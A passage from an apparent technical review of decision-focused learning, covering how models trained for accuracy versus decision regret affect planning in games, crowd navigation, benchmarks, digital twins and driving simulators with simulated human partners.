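| How the leader chooses | Leader's number | Follower's number | Leader's payoff |
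|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth and plays the Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Wrongly predicts that numbers below 0.75 are disastrous | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.62 |
| Knows the truth and anticipates the response | 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player wants to change alone. A leader who plays it ignores that choosing a higher number would lead the follower to choose a higher one too. The wrong prediction helps because it happens to correct for this. A Stackelberg leader who knows the truth already accounts for the follower's response, so a false prediction can't help. The result is therefore better evidence for modeling the response than for preferring false predictions.

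Handina and colleagues tested training on the leader's payoff in two simulated games, one based on GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park and the other on ridership at 123 subway stations in Manhattan. They compared the two-stage approach with a method that alternates between training for accuracy and for payoff. In the elephant game, the alternating method cut the average loss from 0.83 to 0.17 but raised the mean prediction error from 0.11 to 0.46. In the subway game, the loss fell from 13.6 to 12.6 while the error rose from 0.41 to 0.74. Both simulations computed the attackers' best response to each plan. Real poachers may know less about the elephants and respond less predictably.

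### The frozen robot

Ignoring people's responses can also cause problems when they are willing to cooperate. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd stops or makes an unnecessary detour because its planner can't find a safe way forward. The planner forecasts each person's path separately and then looks for a path that avoids them all. The forecasts become less certain further into the future, so the area each person might occupy grows until no clear path is left.

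More accurate forecasts help if the crowd is sparse. But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot can freeze even when its planner knows exactly where each person will walk. If the planner treats those paths as fixed, the robot has to fit between them, and each additional person leaves less space. Suppose three people are walking side by side toward a robot 0.5 meters wide, with gaps of 0.4 meters between them. They would move apart to let someone through, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed will not find a wide enough gap.

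One solution is to predict how people will respond to each path the robot could take. Trautman warns that if such a model assumes everyone will give way, the robot will be aggressive and potentially dangerous. He instead forecasts the paths of the robot and the people jointly. The method starts with a separate forecast for each of them, including the robot, and then reduces the probability of combinations in which any two come close together. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the probability by

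1 − *α* exp(−*d*²/(2*h*²)),

where *d* is the distance between them, *α* sets the strength of the effect, and *h* sets its range. With *α* = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet and close to 1 when they are far apart. The most probable combination can then be one in which people move apart and the robot passes between them. The robot starts to follow its part of that combination, and the planner updates the forecast as people move. If someone doesn't make room, the forecast changes and the robot goes around them.

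Trautman tested several robot planners over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at Caltech. A planner that forecast each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the joint model. At densities of nearly one person per square meter, that version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the diners were free to respond, though it comes from a single dining hall. Cars merging into dense traffic also depend on cooperation.

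### What training on regret can and cannot repair

Decision-focused learning usually calculates regret from recorded outcomes, as if they would have been the same whatever the planner did. When people respond, the relevant quantity is

regret = *f*(*x̂*, *c*(*x̂*)) − lowest possible value of *f*(*x*, *c*(*x*)),

where *x̂* is the action chosen with the model. For the bus operator that has cut service to zero, the usual regret is zero, while regret that includes the response is 0.25. Changing the training objective from accuracy to the usual regret would not save the bus service.

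Training on regret works for the ranger if the poachers respond as assumed, because the elephants' locations don't depend on the patrols and the training objective already accounts for the poachers' response. If the objective gets that response wrong, training will produce patrols suited to poachers who behave differently from the real ones.

Every patient in the hospital's original records got radiotherapy, so the records contain no information about survival without it. Neither squared error nor regret can supply that information. The hospital needs a trial or outside evidence about the treatment, and a model that predicts survival both with and without radiotherapy. SAHELI likewise makes separate predictions for women who do and don't get a call.

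Training on the usual regret could make the robot's freezing worse. In recordings of people walking without a robot, nobody makes room for one. A path through a gap that people would have widened for the robot therefore counts as a collision, and training would teach the robot to avoid such paths.

Miller and colleagues propose first fitting a model of how people respond, then choosing the best action under it. This is the two-stage approach, except that the model predicts what will happen after each possible action. If the bus operator knew that the response was linear, it could estimate that response from ridership at two service levels and would then choose full service. Kim and Perdomo proved that a single predictor can serve many objectives even when decisions affect outcomes, as long as the decisions don't also change the features the predictor uses, so the argument for a reusable model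 still holds in some of these settings.

A decision-maker can also find better decisions by trial, without modeling the response. Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, split the effect of a small change in the decision into two parts. The first is the effect if behavior stays the same, which existing data can show. The second is the effect of people's response, which they estimate by trying slightly different decisions. At a service level of 0.5, the bus operator's ridership is 0.375. With ridership fixed, net benefit changes at a rate of 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125 as service increases, which suggests cutting service. The response adds 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, for a total of 0.25, so the operator should expand service.

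This method can require many trials. An operator with 50 routes would have to test 50 slightly different timetables before each change. The method also guarantees only reaching a point where small changes make almost no difference, and zero service is such a point. In experiments by Du and colleagues, methods with a response model needed less data when the model had the right form, but their own method still worked when people's responses didn't fit the model. A model therefore still has to be accurate, specifically about how people respond.

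How people respond to a decision is hard to measure because their behavior also changes for other reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) lists seasonal effects, policy changes and market forces among these. A bus operator that cut service just before the summer holidays would lose some riders because of the holidays and could mistake this loss for a response to the cut. Choosing at random which routes to cut would let the operator separate the two effects.

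## How a model is trained for a decision, and what benchmarks show

Most predictive models learn by gradient descent. The training algorithm makes a prediction, measures the loss, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Gradient descent works well with squared error but usually fails with regret, so decision-focused learning needs a substitute for regret that a model can learn from.

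### One training step

Consider again the driver whose two routes take 10 and 11 minutes. From features such as the weather and the time of day, the model predicts 10.6 and 10.4 minutes, so the planner picks the second route, for a regret of 1 minute. The training algorithm now needs the gradient, the rate at which regret changes with each of the model's parameters *ω*. Mandi and colleagues write it as a product of three rates:

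d regret/d*ω* = (d regret/d*x*) × (d*x*/d*ĉ*) × (d*ĉ*/d*ω*).

The model's parameters affect its prediction, the prediction affects the action, and the action affects regret.

The middle rate is zero almost everywhere. If the first prediction falls from 10.6 to 10.5, the planner still picks the second route and the regret is still 1 minute, so the gradient doesn't show that lowering this prediction would help. Where the two predictions are tied, the route jumps and the rate is undefined. The same problem affects every linear program. The planner can always find a best action among the finitely many corners of the feasible set, so the action jumps from one corner to another. Squared error has a useful gradient here, 1.2 for the first prediction and −1.2 for the second, so training lowers the first and raises the second.

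### Smoothing the planner's choice

One remedy is to let the action change gradually during training. In a method that Mandi and colleagues describe, the planner minimizes

*ĉ* · *x* + *μ*‖*x*‖²

instead of *ĉ* · *x*. The extra term makes it costly to put everything on one route, so the planner may split the trips between them. The share on the first route is 1/2 − (*ĉ*₁ − *ĉ*₂)/(4*μ*), kept between 0 and 1. With *μ* = 0.5, that share is 0.4 and the average regret is 0.6 minutes. Lowering the first prediction by 0.1 raises the share to 0.45 and cuts the regret to 0.55, so the gradient now points the right way. After training, the planner drops the extra term and picks a single route.

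When *μ* is 0.05, the planner again puts every trip on the second route, and the gradient is again zero. At very large values of *μ*, it splits the trips almost evenly whatever the model predicts, and that split has little to do with the real decision.

Another method adds random noise to the predictions and averages the resulting regret. If the noise on each route's time has a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, the planner picks the first route about 39% of the time, and the average regret is 0.61. The method works with any planner because it only needs to run the planner repeatedly. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) points out that more noise gives more informative gradients but can change which predictions look best.

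### Replacing regret with an easier loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas kept the planner as it was and replaced the decision loss with a substitute called SPO+:

SPO+ = max over *x* in *S* of (*c* − 2*ĉ*) · *x* + 2*ĉ* · *x\**(*c*) − *c* · *x\**(*c*).

This loss is never smaller than regret, and it is convex in the prediction, so training on the predictions can't get stuck in a false minimum. For the two routes it simplifies to max(0, 1 − 2*m*), where *m* is the number of minutes by which the model predicts the first route to be faster. Here *m* is −0.2 and the loss is 1.4. The gradient is 2 with respect to the first route's predicted time and −2 with respect to the second's.

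The loss reaches zero once the model predicts that the first route is at least half a minute faster, which is half the true gap. SPO+ therefore trains the model to favor the faster route by some margin, so that a small error doesn't reverse the choice. Calculating the loss requires a record of the true travel time of every route, including those nobody took.

A third remedy is to learn the loss itself. In LODL, a method that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2022, the algorithm samples predictions near the truth for each training case, runs the planner on them, and fits a simple formula to the resulting regrets. One such formula is a weighted squared error:

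*w*₁(*ĉ*₁ − *c*₁)² + *w*₂(*ĉ*₂ − *c*₂)².

Another version weights overestimates and underestimates differently. An overestimate for the driver's first route can lead to the wrong choice, while an underestimate alone cannot, so the fitted formula would mostly penalize overestimates. After fitting the formula, the algorithm can train the model without running the planner again. But the formula may fit regret badly. Signorelli and Lombardi found that LODL's results varied considerably with the type of formula.

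### Decisions that follow one another

ARMMAN's weekly call list is a sequential decision, because a call this week can affect who is listening next week. Researchers often describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of possible situations (states), the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. A model predicts the probabilities, and the planner computes a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

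Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, base their training method on the occupancy measure. This is the expected number of times that the planner will be in state *s* and take action *a*, with later visits counting for less:

*y*(*s*, *a*) = sum over *t* of *β*ᵗ × Pr(state *s* and action *a* at time *t*),

where *β* is a discount factor below 1. The total reward is then linear in *y*. The predicted probabilities enter through constraints that require the visits to each state to match the arrivals there.

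Suppose a woman who is listening now continues each week with probability *p* and never resumes once she stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, her expected discounted weeks of listening total 1/(1 − 0.9*p*), which is 3.57 if *p* is 0.8 and 5.26 if *p* is 0.9. This total changes with *p* even when the call list stays the same, so the gradient is no longer zero.

Because of the same property, a model can appear to gain 1.69 weeks of listening by predicting 0.9 when the true *p* is 0.8, although nobody listens any longer. Zhao and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss that penalize visit counts that are impossible under the true probabilities. Here, the first term exactly cancels the false gain and the second penalizes the exaggeration. They prove that the true probabilities minimize the corrected loss. To soften the jumps that remain when the best policy changes, they also average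 the solutions of several randomly simplified versions of the problem.

The method was tested on three simulated tasks. In one, balancing a pole on a moving cart, average regret was about 45 for the two-stage approach, 10 for an earlier decision-focused method and 3 for the best version of the method. In a stock-ordering task, where the model predicts customer demand, the two-stage approach was already competitive and the gain was modest.

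### Digital twins that rank policies

A digital twin is a simulator of a particular system, such as a patient or a factory, used to compare plans before choosing one. Developers usually train it to predict the system's next state as accurately as possible. Amad and van der Schaar (2026) proved in *DT²* that if a twin cannot match the system exactly, the most accurate twin will always rank some set of policies wrongly for some objective.

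In one of their examples, an action *a* changes the system's state by *a* − *a*³ on average, but the twin can only learn a straight line. When the data contain actions spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the line with the lowest squared error has a slope of −0.35. The three policies being compared always take the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58, respectively. An action of 0.58 raises the state by 0.38, but the twin predicts a fall of 0.20, so it ranks the policies in reverse. As in Liu's example of the two routes, large values that don't matter for the choice determine the fit.

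Amad and van der Schaar add a ranking loss to the usual prediction loss:

ranking loss = 1 − average over pairs of tanh(*Δ*/*α*) × tanh(*Δ̂*/*α*).

For each pair of policies, *Δ* is the true difference in value and *Δ̂* is the twin's estimate of it. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, with a steepness set by *α*, so the loss falls as the twin ranks more pairs correctly. Pairs with nearly equal values have little effect on the loss. A weight *λ* balances the two losses.

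The true values are usually unknown, so the method estimates them from recorded data using fitted Q-evaluation. Across six simulated control tasks and five types of network, with *λ* = 0.1, average regret fell 54%, from 4.08 to 1.88, while the error in predicting the next state rose 17%. In a simulation of cancer treatment with five candidate plans, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0, while prediction error rose only 2%. Regret also fell by about half on 11 policies not used to train the twin.

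Fitted Q-evaluation can also rank policies without a twin. In three of the six control tasks, it led to lower regret than the best decision-targeted twin. The twin's advantage is that a doctor can inspect the simulated course of treatment and reject it if it looks implausible.

### What the benchmarks found

Mandi and colleagues compared eleven decision-focused methods on seven problems and published their code and data. Geng, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking PtO and PnO Methods in the Predictive Combinatorial Optimization Regime*, compared the two-stage approach with ten decision-focused methods on eight problems. They normally used the same small neural network for every method and kept the version with the lowest regret on validation data, so even the two-stage approach got some help from being selected by regret.

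The table gives results for seven of the problems. Regret is a percentage of the best achievable value, except in the portfolio row. The last column counts the decision-focused methods that beat the two-stage approach, out of those that Geng and colleagues could run.

| Problem | What the model predicts | Two-stage | SPO+ | LODL | Best decision-focused | Beat two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
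| Knapsack, artificial data | Item values | 6.60 | 6.22 | 6.04 | 6.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Knapsack, energy data | Electricity prices | 8.75 | 8.41 | 9.57 | 8.08 | 4 of 10 |
| Machine scheduling | Electricity prices | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 5 of 9 |
| Advertising budget | Which users a website reaches | 20.33 | 5.56 | 25.70 | 5.56 | 5 of 9 |
| Choosing the top items | Item values | 0.11 | 160.41 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 of 9 |
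| Matching | Citations between papers | 92.96 | 93.33 | 91.11 | 91.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Share portfolio | Share returns | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 2 of 10 |

Decision-focused learning made a large difference in the advertising budget problem, where SPO+ cut regret by almost three-quarters. In the scheduling and knapsack problems (a knapsack problem is choosing which items to take under a limit on total weight), even the best method improved on the two-stage approach by less than one percentage point. Every method did badly at matching, which had only 20 training cases and 6 test cases.

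Geng and colleagues conclude that decision-focused learning is better on seven of the eight problems. But that result compares the two-stage approach with the best of up to ten decision-focused methods on each problem. Decision-focused methods won only 29 of the 67 pairings in the table. A developer who must pick one in advance therefore has a lower chance than seven in eight of beating the two-stage approach. The most dependable method trains the model to rank a stored list of possible actions correctly, and it beat the two-stage approach on five of the seven problems.

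The two-stage approach did best on the task of choosing the top items, in which item values follow a simple curve. Geng and colleagues note that earlier work had found the opposite and attribute the difference to their more flexible network. Their result fits the theory for well-specified models. Network size also mattered in the knapsack problem with energy data. With 8 units in each hidden layer, SPO+ had a regret of 7.8 and the two-stage approach 9.5. With 128 units, regret rose to 9.0 for SPO+ and fell to 8.3 for the two-stage approach, although the list-ordering method still did slightly better, at 7.8.

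Training for accuracy can also prepare a model for decision-focused learning. Geng and colleagues trained models on squared error for 150 passes through the data and then on decisions for another 150. For two methods that otherwise never use the true costs, this combined training beat training on decisions alone, on four of the seven problems for one method and five for the other.

The eighth problem uses records of 269,329 people who received advertisements for loans from a financial technology company in 2023. The model predicts how likely each person is to respond to each combination of advertising channels, and the planner divides a fixed budget among them. Geng and colleagues measured uplift, the difference in response between people whose recorded advertisements matched the planner's choice and people whose advertisements did not. Uplift was 0.069 for the two-stage approach and 0.135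 for the best decision-focused method. Because these estimates come from past records rather than a live test, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Most of the eight benchmark problems involve predicting costs, prices or demand, and only two, the advertising budget and the loan advertisements, involve what individual people do. For the budget problem, researchers created artificial features by multiplying the true answers by random numbers. So although the benchmarks are good evidence about training methods, they are weak evidence about models of human behavior.

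### The cost of computing decisions

Decision-focused learning is slow because the planner usually has to solve an optimization problem for every training case on every pass through the data. In the scheduling benchmark, one pass took 0.4 seconds with the two-stage approach and 110 seconds with SPO+. Training can become impractical for larger problems.

Signorelli and Lombardi replace most of this work with a statistical estimate of regret, based on problems that the planner has already solved. The estimate includes a measure of its uncertainty, and the planner solves the real problem only when that uncertainty is too high. On a problem with 1,000 sets of items to choose from, this method finished training in 818 seconds, with a regret of 1.51. The method it was designed to speed up reached the 900-second limit with a regret of 3.54. However, SPO+ gave much better decisions than either method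 on the one problem that met SPO+'s assumptions.

*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes a method that runs the planner only occasionally and reuses the results, which makes it nearly as fast as the two-stage approach. On larger problems, the quadratic smoothing method eventually reached slightly lower regret but took roughly 100 times as long. For sequential decisions, a version of Zhao and colleagues' method that groups similar states was about 40 times faster than the earlier decision-focused method on a large stock-ordering problem.

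Methods designed to train faster can produce worse decisions. *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (2026) reports that three such methods had higher regret than SPO+ when every method could train for as long as it needed.

*PolyStepOR* (2026) describes a training method that needs only the total cost of each decision it tries, not the true cost of every option. The method found better routes than training on squared error did when the relationship between features and costs was strongly nonlinear. In six knapsack and scheduling settings, its regret did not differ significantly from that of the best competing method.

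### What the model no longer provides

A model trained only on regret may not produce usable forecasts, as with the lines Elmachtoub and Grigas trained on decision loss. If such a model gives a woman a 90% chance of dropping out of a health program, a health worker cannot assume that nine in ten women like her will drop out. The number may reflect only where she should be on the call list.

How far predictions drift depends on the method. In one knapsack case from Geng and colleagues, SPO+ raised the value of the chosen items from 17 to 18 by rating one item higher and another lower. Its predictions stayed in roughly the same range as those of the two-stage approach, while a method that never used the true values produced very different numbers. Adding a prediction loss to the training objective, as Amad and van der Schaar do, limits the drift. Developers then have to decide how much regret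 to accept in exchange for more readable forecasts.

A model can also perform worse when the planner's constraints change. Geng and colleagues trained models for a knapsack with a capacity of 30 and tested them, without retraining, at capacities of 60, 90 and 120. The two-stage approach and LODL maintained their performance and SPO+ improved, but several other decision-focused methods got worse. The improvement may partly reflect an easier task, since the 20 items weigh about 110 in total and nearly all of them fit at a capacity of 120.

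A new objective may require retraining, because the old one determined which errors the model learned to avoid. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2026) propose to keep training the model as the objective and the data change. They proved limits on the accumulated regret, and their algorithms outperformed two standard methods in a knapsack experiment.

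## Simulation experiments that separate accuracy from usefulness

Designers use models of human behavior for planning and for training. When a robot plans with a model, as driving planners do with forecasts of other road users, an error in the model can change the robot's next action. In training, the model plays the part of a person in a simulator while the robot practices. Developers of AI assistants use simulated users in the same way. Once training has produced a policy, the robot no longer needs the model. A planning model has to lead directly to good actions, while a training model has to create situations that teach the robot to deal with people, so a model that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other.

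### Objective mismatch

The first simulation tests of whether more accurate models lead to better results studied machines rather than people. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the model-based version, it also learns a model of how its surroundings respond to each action and uses that model to plan. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these programs train the model to predict the next state accurately but use it to earn reward. The paper calls this objective mismatch, a term that applies whenever someone trains or ranks a model by one measure but uses it for a different goal.

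*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with camera images. A model too small to predict the whole image may learn to predict the background, because this reduces squared error more than predicting the small moving objects that the controller needs information about.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They compared each model's accuracy, measured by log loss, with the reward that a controller achieved by planning with it. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to produce higher rewards. Accuracy on data spread over all possible states had no clear relationship with reward. A good controller spends most of its time in the states that experts visit, so a model's accuracy in other states has little effect on the controller's performance.

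They also searched for a model that was accurate but bad for control. They started with a cart model that earned a reward of 176, out of a maximum of about 180, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The search lowered the reward to 98 while slightly improving the model's accuracy, so a good accuracy score cannot guarantee good control. The result doesn't show how common such models are, because ordinary training doesn't search for them. Ordinary training did cause a milder version of the problem. When the models learned from data covering all states, reward peaked and then declined while prediction error on new data was still slowly falling.

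As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave each observation a weight that shrank with its distance from the best path through the task, much like the extra weight given to observations near the switching point in Liu's example of the two routes. This improved control when there was little data, but made results more variable when there was a lot. Using only observations very close to the best path made control worse, because the controller sometimes strayed from the path and the model had not learned what happens there. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, and a designer who knew it would have less need for a model. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many other remedies proposed since.

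### The same total error in different places

The models that Lambert and colleagues compared differed in many ways at once. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang isolated one difference by keeping the total error fixed and changing where it fell. In their 8-by-8 grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 moves. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six matter to the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a color, a switch that flips at every step, and two moving objects.

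They made 48 models by adding random noise to perfect predictions, with separate noise levels for relevant and irrelevant variables. They also trained seven neural networks, for a total of 55 models. For each model, they calculated

error = average over 10 predicted steps of the sum over *j* of *w*ⱼ(*ŝ*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ)²,

where *ŝ*ⱼ is the predicted value of variable *j*, *s*ⱼ is its true value, and *w*ⱼ is its weight. For total error, all 12 weights are equal. For decision-relevant error, the weights of the irrelevant variables are zero. The table shows four of the models with added noise.

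| Noise added to the predictions | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Moderate, irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Heavy, irrelevant variables only | 1.864 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Mostly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The second and fourth models differ by less than 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success. The third has 12 times the total error of the fourth but does as well as the perfect model. The perfect model has a small error because the two moving objects move unpredictably.

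Across all 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A value of −1 would mean that the model with the lower error always had the higher success rate. Among the 48 models with added noise, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

The planner reads only the six relevant variables, so noise on the others was certain not to affect its choices, as Wang, Fan and Huang prove. The experiment is more informative about how much error in the relevant variables the planner could tolerate. Success stayed at 97% when the noise on positions was 0.10 of a cell per step, then fell to 85% at 0.20 and 46% at 0.30. Small errors disappear because the planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell. Errors in the relevant variables did more harm when the planner planned further ahead, because the noise builds up with each predicted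 step.

### Finding out which errors matter

Wang, Fan and Huang knew which variables were relevant because they had designed the simulated world. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, they put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant variables. The resulting error measure had a correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error. Even adding one irrelevant variable, color, to the correct list weakened the correlation among the 48 models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did not weaken it, but only because every model had similar noise on all six.

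Relevance also depends on the task. In another version of the world, the color determines which of two goals is safe and which is a hazard. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the color to a model with the same amount of noise on the switch. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new task, the model with noise on the switch still succeeded 97% of the time, but the model with noise on the color succeeded only 82% of the time, even though its total error was slightly lower (0.310 against 0.333). *Not All Errors Matter* describes this as a reversal of rankings, although the models had tied on the original task.

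Neither measure ranked the seven neural networks reliably. A network trained to predict only the relevant variables had the lowest error on both measures but succeeded only 4% of the time. It made its later predictions from states unlike any in its training data, so they became inaccurate.

In a separate test, a network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it did not predict that the agent would have the key after picking it up. The planner therefore found no way through the door and never reached the goal. A pedestrian model could have the same weakness if people rarely step into the road in its training data, because missing those few cases would barely raise its average error.

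The grid world contains no people, so it cannot show how the errors of real behavioral models divide between relevant and irrelevant features. It does suggest that designers need to work out which features matter for each task before using such a measure.

### Training against simulated people

A training partner influences a robot's actions only through what the robot learns, so the variables that matter for planning are a poor guide to the partner's value. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the partners that most resemble people produce the best policies. In one of its two tasks, a car earns reward for driving fast on a highway without crashing. In the other, a robot hand reaches for an object that a person is holding out.

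For the highway, they built eight models of drivers. Three follow standard rules for keeping distance and changing lanes, three are neural networks that imitate drivers recorded by drones above German highways, and two accelerate and steer at random. For the handover, they built six models of the person giving the object, based on 1,281 recorded hand movements. They split the recordings in each task and fitted every model twice, once as a training partner and once as a test partner. They then trained a policy against each training partner and tested it against all the test partners for that task.

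They defined the regret of a realism metric as

regret = (*R*_best − *R*_chosen) / (*R*_best − *R*_worst),

where each *R* is a policy's average reward over all the test partners. *R*_chosen belongs to the policy trained against the partner that the metric rates as most realistic. If the best policy earns 25, the worst earns 15 and the chosen one earns 21, the regret is 4/10, or 0.4. Unlike the regret in earlier sections, this measures the choice of a training partner, not the choice of an action. It is 0 when the metric picks the best partner and 1 when it picks the worst.

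| What the metric compares with recordings | Regret on the highway | Regret in the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of speeds | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Distribution of accelerations | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Average over all measured features | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance between neural-network summaries | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |

No metric was reliable in both the highway and handover tasks. The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of two sets of data. Its regret on the highway ranged from 0.00 to 0.85, depending on the size of the network that summarized the trajectories. Density, which counts how many simulated trajectories fall close to real ones, worked well in the handover, with a regret of at most 0.07, but its regret reached 0.85 in one highway setting.

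With so few models to choose from, a tiny difference in realism can change the regret greatly. In the handover, the model that matched human speeds best scored 0.068 (lower is better) and produced the worst policy. The runner-up scored 0.069, and its policy had a regret of only 0.07. Jiang and colleagues also compare each metric with the average regret of all the metrics, which they treat as equivalent to choosing a partner at random. It isn't equivalent, so this comparison doesn't establish whether a metric is better than chance.

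### Why crash-prone drivers were useful partners

The rule-based drivers looked the most natural and almost never crashed. The imitating networks had crash rates of 45% to 63%, yet they often produced better policies. The best highway partner had the 63% crash rate, but it was also the closest to the recordings on the average of speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and relative speed. That average doesn't include crashes, so whether this partner was unrealistic depends on the measure.

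The two random drivers had crash rates of 91% and 98%, and the policies trained against them performed poorly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult behavior helps a policy learn to cope with danger, as long as the behavior is orderly enough to learn from. They did not test this explanation, which would require changing how often a partner creates danger while keeping the rest of its behavior the same.

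The choice of test partners also favored policies that could handle dangerous drivers. Five of the eight driver models crashed often, and each model counted equally toward a policy's average reward. A car on a real highway would rarely meet such drivers, so this average may not reflect how well a policy would do there.

But the crash-prone partners were useful even when the test drivers were orderly. The Intelligent Driver Model, one of the rule-based models, sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. A policy trained against this model earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested against it. Policies trained against five of the other models, including all three crash-prone networks, earned more in the same test.

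This result seems to conflict with the idea that practice should resemble the test. With unlimited practice and a perfect learning method, a policy trained against the test partner would do at least as well as any other. But the policies in this experiment had only 40,000 steps of practice, and a partner with a crash rate of 0.06% gives a policy few dangerous moments to learn from. Slight differences between the training and test versions of each model may also have contributed. The result therefore applies to limited practice and might change with more practice or a different learning method.

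Jiang and colleagues tested these policies only with other models, and their handover simulation reduces each hand to a moving point. Their experiment shows that realism metrics can fail to identify the partner that leads to the highest reward in simulation. Learning which partner would best prepare a robot for people would require tests such as cooperation games with human partners.

### When realism helps in driving simulators

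Realism scores can also be misleading because simulators are scored under different conditions from those used in training. A traffic simulator usually controls every car when it is scored, but during training one car is controlled by the driving policy being trained. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested three simulators by making one car follow its recorded path while the simulator controlled the rest, and measured the share of scenes in which this lowered the realism score by more than 0.05.

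| Simulator | Standard realism score | Scenes that became less realistic |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP had a higher realism score than TrafficBots but lost realism in twice as many scenes. SMART was best on both measures, so the standard realism score is not always misleading. In one TrafficBots scene, the recorded car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. A policy trained in that simulator could learn that stopping at lights causes collisions.

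Schofield and colleagues reduced the problem in TrafficBots by making randomly chosen cars follow their recorded paths during training. The share of scenes that became less realistic fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, although the standard score dropped slightly, to 0.655. They did not train driving policies, so the effect on driving is still unknown. *SimScale* (2025) compared trained policies and found a small benefit from simulated traffic that reacts to the car. The driving score rose from 43.7 to 44.4 with one type of network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another, even though the reactive version had fewer simulated examples.

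Instead of using a model of human drivers, some developers train a policy against copies of itself, a method called self-play. The copies can develop driving habits that work with each other but not with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained through self-play for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

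Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a small amount of human data can reduce this problem. They fitted a model to recorded human driving, then trained policies through about 63 years of simulated driving in self-play, with a penalty for acting differently from the model. They tested the policies in traffic where every other road user followed a recorded path.

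| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, although the policies left the road more often. With sixty times as much data, at-fault collisions fell no further, but total collisions did. Because each policy practiced with copies of itself, the penalty made both the policy and its partners more human-like. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of driving like a person from that of practicing with more human-like partners.

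Cornelisse and colleagues counted at-fault collisions separately because the recorded road users could not react. A recorded car could hit the policy's car from behind when a real driver would have braked.

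## Scoring road-user forecasts on recorded traffic

Developers usually use recorded traffic rather than simulators to compare forecasters of other road users, because recordings contain what real drivers and pedestrians did. The forecaster gets a map and the recent movements of everyone nearby, and predicts where they will go over the next few seconds.

### How benchmarks rank forecasts

A driver approaching a junction may turn or go straight, so benchmarks let a forecaster submit several paths for each road user, usually six, with a confidence for each. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, describe how two popular benchmarks score them. The basic distance score is the minimum final displacement error:

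minFDE = min over *k* of ‖*ŷ*ₖ − *y*‖,

where *y* is the point the road user reached and *ŷ*ₖ is the end of the *k*th forecast path. Only the best of the six paths counts. The Argoverse 2 benchmark ranks forecasters by a version that adds (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the confidence in the best path. The Waymo benchmark instead draws a window around the true endpoint and checks which paths end inside it, starting with those the forecaster was most confident about. Further paths in the same window earn nothing.

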